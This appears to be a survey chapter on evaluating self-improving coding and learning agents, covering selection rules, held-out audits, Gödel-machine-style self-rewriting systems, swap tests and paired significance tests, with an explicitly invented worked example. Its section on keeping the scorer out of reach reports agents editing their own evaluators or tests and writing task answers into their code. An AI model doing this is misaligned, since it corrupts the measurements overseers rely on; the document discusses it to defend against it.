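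Hu and Tang found a similar loss over whole runs. With 16 selection items, runs using a strict paired test gained 7.4 and 12.3 points less on TREC than runs that accepted any increase. Two gentler rules did no better on average than accepting any increase. One used a threshold calibrated on earlier runs, and the other chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the rest. These results are compatible with ZayxShawn's, because the TREC loops had many moderate improvements to find, while ZayxShawn's agents had either one large improvement to find or almost nothing. A strict rule is a good choice when a bad change would be very harmful or most proposals are useless, but a poor one when many small improvements are available.

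PACE's 5% limit applies to each proposed change, not to the whole run. If the improver proposes 100 useless changes, the loop may accept up to five on average. If the improver has seen results on the development tasks, it can tailor its next proposal to them, which undermines the limit even for that one proposal.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that guarantees a 5% error limit over the whole run. The improver learns only whether each change was accepted, and REUSE divides the 5% limit among all possible sequences of decisions. In 200-round experiments in which a language model tuned data classifiers, REUSE accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false. REUSE's final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

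That protection requires a lot of data. With eight proposals per round and half of the error limit reserved for the acceptance test, a change needs 11 wins without a loss to pass in the first round. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, a new change needs 30. Sun and colleagues had 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples, but most agent suites have far fewer tasks.

### Auditing the result on held-out tasks

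Evaluators who lack the resources for such a strict rule can let the loop accept mistakes and measure the outcome separately. Hu and Tang did this with an audit that scored only the initial and final instructions, on 64 items not used in selection. For loops with 16 selection items, the gain the loop reported was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to score candidates.

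An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was actually more accurate than the small audit, with a typical error of 4.7 points against 6.7, though it remained slightly too high on average. An audit therefore has to be large enough for the gain it is meant to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain d at the 5% level, the number of tasks is roughly:

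n = 7.8 × q / d²

If the agents' results differ on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 160 tasks, and detecting a 5-point gain takes about 620. Testing each agent several times and averaging the results reduces the number of tasks needed, but only to the extent that the differences come from variation between tests.

If a team gets a disappointing audit result and then audits an earlier checkpoint on the same tasks, those tasks are no longer held out, because the team is again selecting the better score. It then needs fresh tasks to measure how good the chosen agent is.

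## Testing agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent edits software, and its harness is software, so developers can have the agent edit its own code. In the usual loop, the model's weights stay fixed. The agent reads records of its recent failures, picks a weakness such as a clumsy file editor, and writes an improvement into a copy of its code. The loop then runs the copy on a coding benchmark and uses the score to determine whether to keep the copy or how many further copies to make from it.

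A benchmark works as a control only as long as its scores don't influence the agent. When an agent rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well, the scores act as a training signal. Evaluators therefore need two benchmark suites, one that the agent can use freely while it rewrites itself and one that nobody uses until the agent is finished. The initial version of the agent, running the same model, serves as the frozen baseline on both.

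### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) described a theoretical program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In practice, nobody can prove this for a language-model agent's rewrites. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test and added an archive of past agents.

The archive starts with one agent, which can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. At each of 80 steps, the system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with its number of working children, but never reaches zero. The parent studies its own benchmark logs, proposes one feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring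 agents can help, since two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored below their own parents.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the evolution, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of 225, which includes those 50. If each agent solved the same number of the 50 tasks in both evaluations, the initial agent solved 25 of the other 175 and the evolved agent solved 50. The gain on new tasks of the same kind would then be 14.3 points, about 60% of the 24-point gain on the tasks that guided the evolution.

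Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents with other models and on the benchmark not used to evolve them. Scores are in percent.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
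| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The tests with other models make it unlikely that the improvements suit only the model used during evolution. But they use the same benchmark, so they provide little evidence on whether the improvements are specific to its tasks. The last two rows provide better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file, so an agent may learn little from them about working in a large project.

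Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, because the evolved agents make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Comparing agents with equal compute budgets would separate this effect from that of better tools.

Zhang and colleagues compared their full system with two controls. In the fixed-improver control, the initial agent writes every modification, whichever agent is being modified. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. The other control has no archive and always modifies the latest version that can still edit code, so one bad change makes every later improvement harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it needs both the archive and an improver that itself changes.

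How large a score difference must be to count as evidence depends on how much scores vary between whole runs, and few teams can afford to measure that variation. One run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of this kind of search at more than $22,000, most of it for scoring. In their own, cheaper system, writing a modification cost about $0.12 and testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. They ran that system four times with the same models, and the final scores on the full Polyglot set ranged from 32.0% to 35.6%. If other systems vary as much, a gap of three or four points between single runs is weak evidence.

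### What drove the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler loop in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. They define the best agent by a utility that rewards speed and low cost as well as success:

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

An agent that times out on a task loses half its utility for that task. Cutting 150 seconds from a task adds 0.125 to utility, as much as raising the score by 25 percentage points.

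Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a high of 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, the standard error is up to 7 points, so noise probably accounts for some of these swings and may have inflated the 53%, which is the highest of 16 scores. But the agent still scored 51% in the final round, which suggests that most of the rise was real.

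Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower cost. The initial agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the experiment stopped every task after five minutes, so the starting score of 17% was partly a result of the time limit. An evaluator could measure this effect by giving the initial agent more time. If it then scored 35%, half of the 36-point gain would come from working within the limit. That half would still be useful to anyone who pays for the agent's time, but it would not show that the agent had become better at repairing software.

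Gains elsewhere were smaller. The score on competitive programming problems rose from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent barely improved, partly because it often passed the questions to a reasoning model that already did well on them. Scores on all of these benchmarks were used to help choose which agent made the next change, so none was a held-out test.

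### Judging an agent by its descendants

Both systems rely on the assumption that an agent with a high score will also write good modifications. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption is weak. The two systems' measures for picking parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's lineage performed in the long run.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

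pooled score = tasks passed by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass only 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its children pass 6 and 8. A scores higher than B, but pooling each agent's results with its children's gives A 12/30 = 40% and B 18/30 = 60%, so the system would favor B as the next parent. Pooled scores correlated with long-run success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks tested. They also draw on more trials than any one agent's score.

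For each agent, the system draws a random value from the range of pass rates that the evidence allows, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results can therefore be picked even if another has a higher pooled score. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it doesn't have to run a poor agent through a whole set of tasks.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 56.7%, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% for the two earlier systems, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time. The gaps in score are only four and two tasks, so the reduction in processor time is more convincing than the lead in accuracy. Fu and colleagues add that when agents are tested on different random tasks, some look good because they drew easy ones. Their system tests every agent on the same 50 tasks.

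A pooled score is also an ambiguous measure of skill at self-improvement. B's descendants may do well because B writes good modifications, or because B's code is a good base for any agent to build on. The difference hardly matters when choosing the next parent, but it is crucial when claiming that the improver itself has become better.

### ELITE: evolving without benchmark scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark scores from the self-improvement loop of their system, ELITE. In each round, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of itself. Automatic checks discard copies that don't run properly. The agent then reads the surviving code, decides which ideas are compatible, and builds them into one new version, which replaces the old one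 if it passes stricter checks.

The researchers compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines, giving all three the same starting agent and model. The Gödel machines used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. The researchers then tested each method's final agents on those 60 tasks, plus 50 each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. Scores are averages in percent, and hours and cost are for one search.

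| Model and method | Runs | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, initial agent | – | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 3 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 3 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 3 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus, initial agent | – | 33.3 | 48.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
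| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 48.3 | $125 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 1 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | $90 |
| ELITE | 3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 | 7.4 | $20 |

The hours are an unfair measure of the work involved because ELITE wrote up to seven modifications in parallel, while the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote one at a time. Ren and colleagues say they did not match the budgets. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, since the Gödel machines each ran at least 800 trials on benchmark tasks during a search and ELITE ran none.

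With DeepSeek, the Gödel machines gained 27 to 28 points on the Pro tasks that guided them and almost nothing on Verified or Polyglot. Fitting to the benchmark could explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because ELITE, which never saw a Pro score, also gained far more on Pro (25.6 points) than on Verified (9.3) or Polyglot (5.3). The Pro tasks must respond more to harness changes of this kind. Comparing the methods on Verified and Polyglot, which none of them had used, gives better evidence. On those suites, ELITE's worst DeepSeek run beat the best run of either Gödel machine, though by only one or two tasks out of 50.

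Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the methods differ in many other ways. Two variants of ELITE come closer. Both wrote seven modifications per round and kept one whole instead of combining several. In one variant, a model chose the modification by reading the code, and the final agent scored 83.3% on Pro, 68.0% on Verified and 64.0% on Polyglot. In the other, scores on 30 Pro tasks determined the choice, and the final agent scored 91.7%, 70.0% and 62.0%.

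Selecting by score therefore added 8.4 points on the suite that supplied the scores, while the agent solved one more task on one of the other two suites and one fewer on the other. Fitting to the first suite would produce this pattern, but selecting by score didn't noticeably harm transfer. ELITE's better transfer may come more from combining several modifications than from ignoring scores. Each variant had only one run, so another run could change these findings.

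The starting agent was also easy to improve. In one DeepSeek run that the researchers examined afterward, the first accepted version raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Six of the seven modifications in that version produced scores between 76.7% and 83.3% when applied alone. When almost any sensible change helps this much, a loop can improve the agent without using scores. ELITE also improved a stronger starting agent, an established harness called mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other suites. But ELITE depends on its automatic checks. Without them, the final DeepSeek agents scored lower than the starting agent, with 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot.

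### Evo-Bench: improving harnesses across domains

All of these systems work on code, where an agent's task resembles the job of improving itself. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can improve a harness for other kinds of work. Nine models each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve the same bare harness, which had little more than a command line. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the tasks. The nine models could see results on 160 tasks, and the researchers then tested each final harness on 448 others. The table gives the top four models and the lowest-scoring one.

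| Harness written by | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| People (one harness per domain) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

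The best model gained 16.6 points, about 13 of them from search. The starting harness had no dedicated web tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. Office work, where the starting harness was already closer to the human-built one, improved by at most 3.3 points. When GLM-5.2 did the tasks instead of DeepSeek, a harness written by Qwen3.7-Max raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

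Each model had one run, so small differences in rank mean little. The choice of tasks may also favor some models. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, judging this with 12 harnesses taken from four models' trial runs, and three of those four models took the top three places. Because the tasks were selected this way, the gains also don't predict how much a new harness would help on ordinary work.

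Unlike the self-rewriting systems, Evo-Bench starts every improver from the same harness, under the same limits, and scores what it produces on held-out tasks. The benchmark uses this design to compare different models, but it can also compare two versions of the same improver.

### The swap test

When an agent rewrites itself, the improver and the thing it improves change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents, A and B, that both score zero, but any improver can add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would seem far better, although the two are equally good. More data from the same run doesn't help, since the later improver never works on the earlier agent.

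A swap test solves this by giving both improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, so that only the agents they produce differ. In a study of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to its copy and the updated one added 7.2, which is 2.3 points more from the same starting agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver control can show that letting the improver change over a whole run improves results, but not that the final improver would beat the first one on the same job. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends that system, uses the same control and presents it as a test of whether gains come from a better process of self-improvement. Chen and colleagues object that the runs with fixed and changing improvers soon produce different agents, so the improvers no longer work from the same starting point.

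Most claims of a better improver rest on this weaker kind of evidence, or on even less. In Chen and colleagues' census, only 4 of the 26 studies making this claim ran a matched swap test. Three of those found the later improver better, and one had mixed results. Another 3 studies used the same starting agent but didn't state that the budgets matched, 7 used a fixed-improver control, 9 made some other comparison, and 3 made no comparison.

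When an agent improves itself, an evaluator can run the test by treating the starting agent's code as an ordinary software project. The evaluator gives the initial agent and the final agent each a copy of the code and the same instructions to improve it. The starting code should not be an ancestor of the final agent, because the final agent could then copy its own tools into the older version. For the same reason, neither improver should have access to the archive. Chen and colleagues excluded one comparison from their count because the later improver had brought parts of earlier solutions with it. Each improver should also produce several successors, preferably from more than one starting agent, because a single successor may do well by chance.

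### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the scorer or the tests, and the loop will keep an edit that makes them more lenient even if the agent made it by accident. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests. Eight of those 14 studies report no fixed outside reference to constrain those changes.

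Schmidhuber's theoretical machine guarded against this because it could rewrite its goal only after proving that the rewrite was useful according to the present goal. A loop that relies on benchmark scores has no such proof, so its developers have to separate the agent from the scorer. The scorer, the tests and the code that selects which agents to keep should run where the agent has no write permission. ELITE, for example, bars changes to tests and evaluation code, and its Polyglot harness restores the original tests before scoring the agent's work.

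An agent that studies detailed logs of its failures can write the answers to particular tasks into its own code, even if it can't change the scorer. For the untouched suite, the evaluator should store the tasks, answers and logs where neither the agent nor its improver can read them, and should not use the scores to guide the search. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation stops the agent from studying the test, but the scores still determine which rewrites are kept, so the final measurement needs another set of tasks.

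## A worked evaluation, from claim to verdict

The agent in this example and all its scores are invented. It keeps a memory of written lessons and practices on database and web tasks. Its developers claim that practice makes it better at new tasks of those kinds without harming its other abilities. Held-out database and web tasks test whether it improves, and a fixed suite covering other domains tests whether its other abilities decline.

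The held-out set has 50 database tasks and 50 web tasks, and every agent submits one answer per task. The equal-budget control spends the learning agent's share of the practice budget on extra private attempts and chooses its answer without seeing any test results. The numbers of tasks solved are:

| Agent | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 50 | 66 |
| Frozen agent | 50 | 53 |
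| Equal-budget control | – | 62 |
| Learning agent with memory off | – | 54 |

Memory has a reasonable chance of improving a starting score of 50. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that write control programs for robots and save useful routines in a library. The library added an average of 12.0 points where a model scored between 30% and 80% without it, but only 3.0 points below that range and 0.9 above it.

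### Reading the four differences

| Comparison | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rise | 66 − 50 | 16 |
| Rise net of drift | 66 − 53 | 13 |
| Lead over retries | 66 − 62 | 4 |
| Part that depends on memory | 66 − 54 | 12 |

An evaluator who tested only the learning agent would report a gain of 16 points. The frozen agent can't learn, but its score also rose by 3 points, because of luck or a change in the model service or the environment. Subtracting those leaves 13 points. Switching off the memory removes 12 of them, so the memory accounts for nearly all of the remaining gain. But extra attempts raised a frozen agent's score from 53 to 62, so 9 of the 13 points could have been gained without any learning.

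### The exact paired test

Luck could still explain some of these differences. Since all the agents took the same 100 tasks, the evaluator can compare any two agents task by task with McNemar's test. The learning agent alone solved 18 tasks and the frozen agent alone solved 5. The test ignores the other 77, where both succeeded or both failed, because they give no information about which agent is better. If experience made no difference, either agent would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of the remaining 23 tasks, as in a fair coin toss. The test therefore calculates the probability that 23 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 5.

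*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example that is easy to work out by hand. On 20 tasks, a new method fixes 8 of the old method's failures and breaks 1 of its successes. The methods therefore differ on nine tasks, and nine coin tosses have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences. One sequence has no tails and nine have exactly one, so 10 sequences favor the new method at least as strongly as the real result. Another 10 favor the old method as strongly, so the p-value is 20 / 512, or about 0.04.

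In general, if the agents differ on n tasks and the smaller of the two counts is k:

p = 2 × (number of sequences of n tosses with at most k tails) / 2ⁿ

For 18 wins and 5 losses, p = 2 × 44,552 / 8,388,608 = 0.011. If experience made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1% of such experiments. The probability that the agent learned nothing is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

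The learning agent wins 14 tasks and loses 10 against the equal-budget control (p = 0.54). Two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. The learning agent wins 17 and loses 5 against the copy with its memory off (p = 0.02).

This test rarely gives a clear result when two agents differ on only a few tasks. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) applies it to agents that wrote reflections about their earlier attempts. In one comparison the agents with reflections won 10 tasks and lost 2 (p = 0.039), while in another they won 5 and lost 2 (p = 0.45). If two agents differ on fewer than six tasks, p can't fall below 0.05, however many tasks the suite has.

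### What the comparison with retries leaves open

A p-value of 0.54 doesn't show that learning and retrying work equally well. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, warns biologists against this mistake and recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests instead. The 95% interval for the 4-point lead runs from about −6 to 14 points, so learning could be slightly worse than retrying or much better. For an equivalence test, the evaluator would decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as those under 5 points. The methods would count as equivalent only if the 90% interval lay entirely between −5 and 5. That interval runs from −4 to 12, so the evaluator can't call them equivalent either.

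The test was too small to reliably detect a 4-point lead. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) proposes comparing the number of tasks in a test with the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. By that formula, a 13-point gain with this much disagreement needs 99 tasks, so the evaluator's 100 were just enough, but a 4-point lead needs about 1,170.

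A small lead can also reverse on new tasks. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested a coding agent with and without a reminder of its latest finding, which the harness added whenever it shortened a long conversation. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it.

Some memories help far more than retries. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 22.5% of 231 long tasks without memory. Retrying each failed task raised this to 25.1%, and retrying with a helpful memory raised it to 53.7%. The last condition used only helpful memories, which an agent can't count on having in ordinary use. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) reports a smaller but clear lead on a set of arithmetic problems, where a retry with matched compute stayed at 74.0% and the memory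 method reached 81.0%.

Retries are more competitive when an agent can already succeed in a short attempt. On the hardest robot tasks in *SEAR*, two models that typically had their first success within 40 minutes scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with three 40-minute attempts than with one two-hour session. Three slower models scored 5 to 24 points lower with the three shorter attempts. Retries predictably help the invented frozen agent, which solves about half of its tasks on the first attempt.

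### The fixed suite before and after practice

To look for harm elsewhere, the evaluator gives the learning agent 40 tasks in each of five domains, before and after practice.

| Domain | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 25 | +1 |
| Database | 22 | 26 | +4 |
| Knowledge graph | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Games | 22 | 15 | −7 |
| Web | 18 | 20 | +2 |
| Total | 106 | 106 | 0 |

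The total does not show the loss of seven games. Agents often gain some tasks and lose others when they change. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their starting versions, giving each agent eight tries per task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting version had never solved, but failed every try at others that its starting version had solved. One agent's average success rate on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 points even though it failed every try at ten tasks its starting version had solved. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting newly solved and newly failed tasks separately.

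On the games, the agent lost 9 tasks and won 2, so p is 0.07. But the evaluator examined five domains, and the worst of five is more likely to look bad by chance than one chosen in advance. The simplest correction multiplies p by the number of domains, which gives 0.33. A similar correction changed a verdict in *GameEngineBench* (2026), which made 55 comparisons between coding agents. One agent solved 21 tasks that another failed and failed 5 that the other solved. The correction raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.070, so the benchmark recorded a tie.

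The version of the test also affects the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious and preferred a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the games, the mid-p value is 0.04 before correction, just under the usual threshold, and 0.19 after. An evaluator should choose the version and the correction before seeing the results.

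The fall from 22 to 15 still doesn't support the developers' claim that practice did no harm to the agent. With this much disagreement between the two tests, 40 games give an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if it is about nine games or more, so even a smaller, non-significant fall wouldn't have ruled out real harm.

The next step is to rerun the games before attributing the loss to forgetting. When Renor tested the same agent twice without any reminder, 9 of 48 tasks changed outcome. At that rate, 7 or 8 of the 40 games would change even if practice had no effect. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on 200 math problems. It appeared to lose 9 and gain 6, but when they judged each problem by 128 answers instead of one, it lost 1 and gained none.

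The evaluator therefore takes the saved copies from before and after practice and runs each one five times on the games. The frozen agent and the copy with its memory off also play five times. The average scores could point to different causes:

| Copy from before practice | Copy from after practice | Memory off | Frozen agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 | The fall was mostly noise |
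| 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | The model or environment has changed since the first test |
| 22 | 16 | 22 | 22 | The new memories interfere with games |

The evaluator should judge the reruns on their own instead of averaging them with the first result. The evaluator singled out that result because the drop was large, so it probably exaggerates any real loss. The traces may also show a simpler cause, such as runs that hit a length limit. In *Phantom Gains*, a fixed limit on answer length made the most effective training method look at first like the most destructive one.

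### The verdict

The data show that after one course of practice, the agent solved 66 of 100 new database and web tasks, while the same agent without experience solved 53. The 13-point gain has a 95% interval of about 4 to 22 points, and 12 of the 13 points depended on access to the memory.

The results don't support the developers' full claim, because the evaluator has not ruled out harm to game playing. They also don't support the claim that practice made the agent forget how to play. The comparison with retries is unresolved too. Renor words such a result well by stating which effects the interval excludes. Here, the data make it unlikely that learning is more than about 6 points worse than retrying or more than about 14 points better. Because the evaluator didn't test an irrelevant memory, nobody knows how much of the 12 points came from the content of the lessons.

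The supported statement covers new tasks of similar kinds and difficulty. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, show why it shouldn't be extended to harder or different tasks. They trained agents with three self-improvement methods in each of six games. Of the 18 combinations of method and game, scores rose in 16 on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty, in 14 on harder instances, and in only 9 on a different game that required the same main ability.

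### What more learning runs and task orders would add

The paired test compares one trained agent with one frozen agent, so it can't show whether repeating the practice would produce an equally good agent. Ye and colleagues found that adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The balance of gains and losses can also vary. For one self-training method in *Phantom Gains*, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across training runs, so a researcher with only one run could have found either a net gain or a net loss.

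Suppose the evaluator trains five more copies of the invented agent from scratch, each with the practice tasks in a new random order, and the two controls again average 53 and 62. The results are:

| | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the frozen agent | 13 | 9 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Lead over the equal-budget control | 4 | 0 | 6 | −5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

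The evidence that the agent learns is now stronger, although the average gain is smaller than the first one. All six gains are positive, and chance alone would give six gains the same sign only 3% of the time. There is now weaker evidence that learning beats retrying, because the lead has shrunk to 1 point and its sign varies from run to run. The evaluator can also draw some conclusions about the method in general, not just one copy of the agent, but needs a larger held-out set to learn how the method would do on other tasks.

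### A checklist for judging a published claim

Ren and colleagues recommend that every study report the starting score, the score after a fixed budget, the learning curve, results on held-out tasks, losses on tasks the agent used to solve, and the full cost. *SEAR* lists five things that can be mistaken for learning: more attempts, familiar tasks, privileged information, luck and a larger budget. The checklist below combines these with the other problems of a fixed suite. A missing item doesn't refute a claim, but it means the explanation in the last column remains possible.

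| Question | What to look for | Otherwise, the result may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| What is supposed to have improved? | A named ability, and a claim about the agent, its steady progress or its improver | Evidence for a weaker claim |
| Did the test stay the same? | Fixed versions of the tasks, graders and models | An easier test or a new model |
| Does a higher score require more ability? | Working tasks, a protected grader, and a check of successful runs | Shortcuts or leaked answers |
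| Were the test tasks new to the agent? | Tasks that nobody used for learning or for choosing a version | Memorized answers or lucky selection |
| Was there a frozen agent? | The same model and starting harness, run at the same time | Drift |
| Did both agents have the same budget? | Matched attempts, tokens and feedback, with the cost of learning included | Extra computation |
| Did the contents of the memory matter? | Results with memory off and with irrelevant memory | Another change, or the mere presence of extra text |
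| Would it happen again? | Several complete learning runs in different task orders, all reported | One lucky run or a favorable order |
| Is the gain larger than the noise? | Wins and losses on the same tasks, an interval, and a correction for multiple comparisons | Chance |
| Did anything get worse? | Separate results for each domain, including unpracticed ones, with reruns of any large fall | Losses hidden in an average |
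| If there was no gain, could there have been one? | Room for improvement, related tasks, and a test of an informed agent | Tasks with nothing to learn |
| Does the conclusion match the tests? | A claim limited to the kinds of task, difficulty and budget that the researchers tested | Extrapolation |
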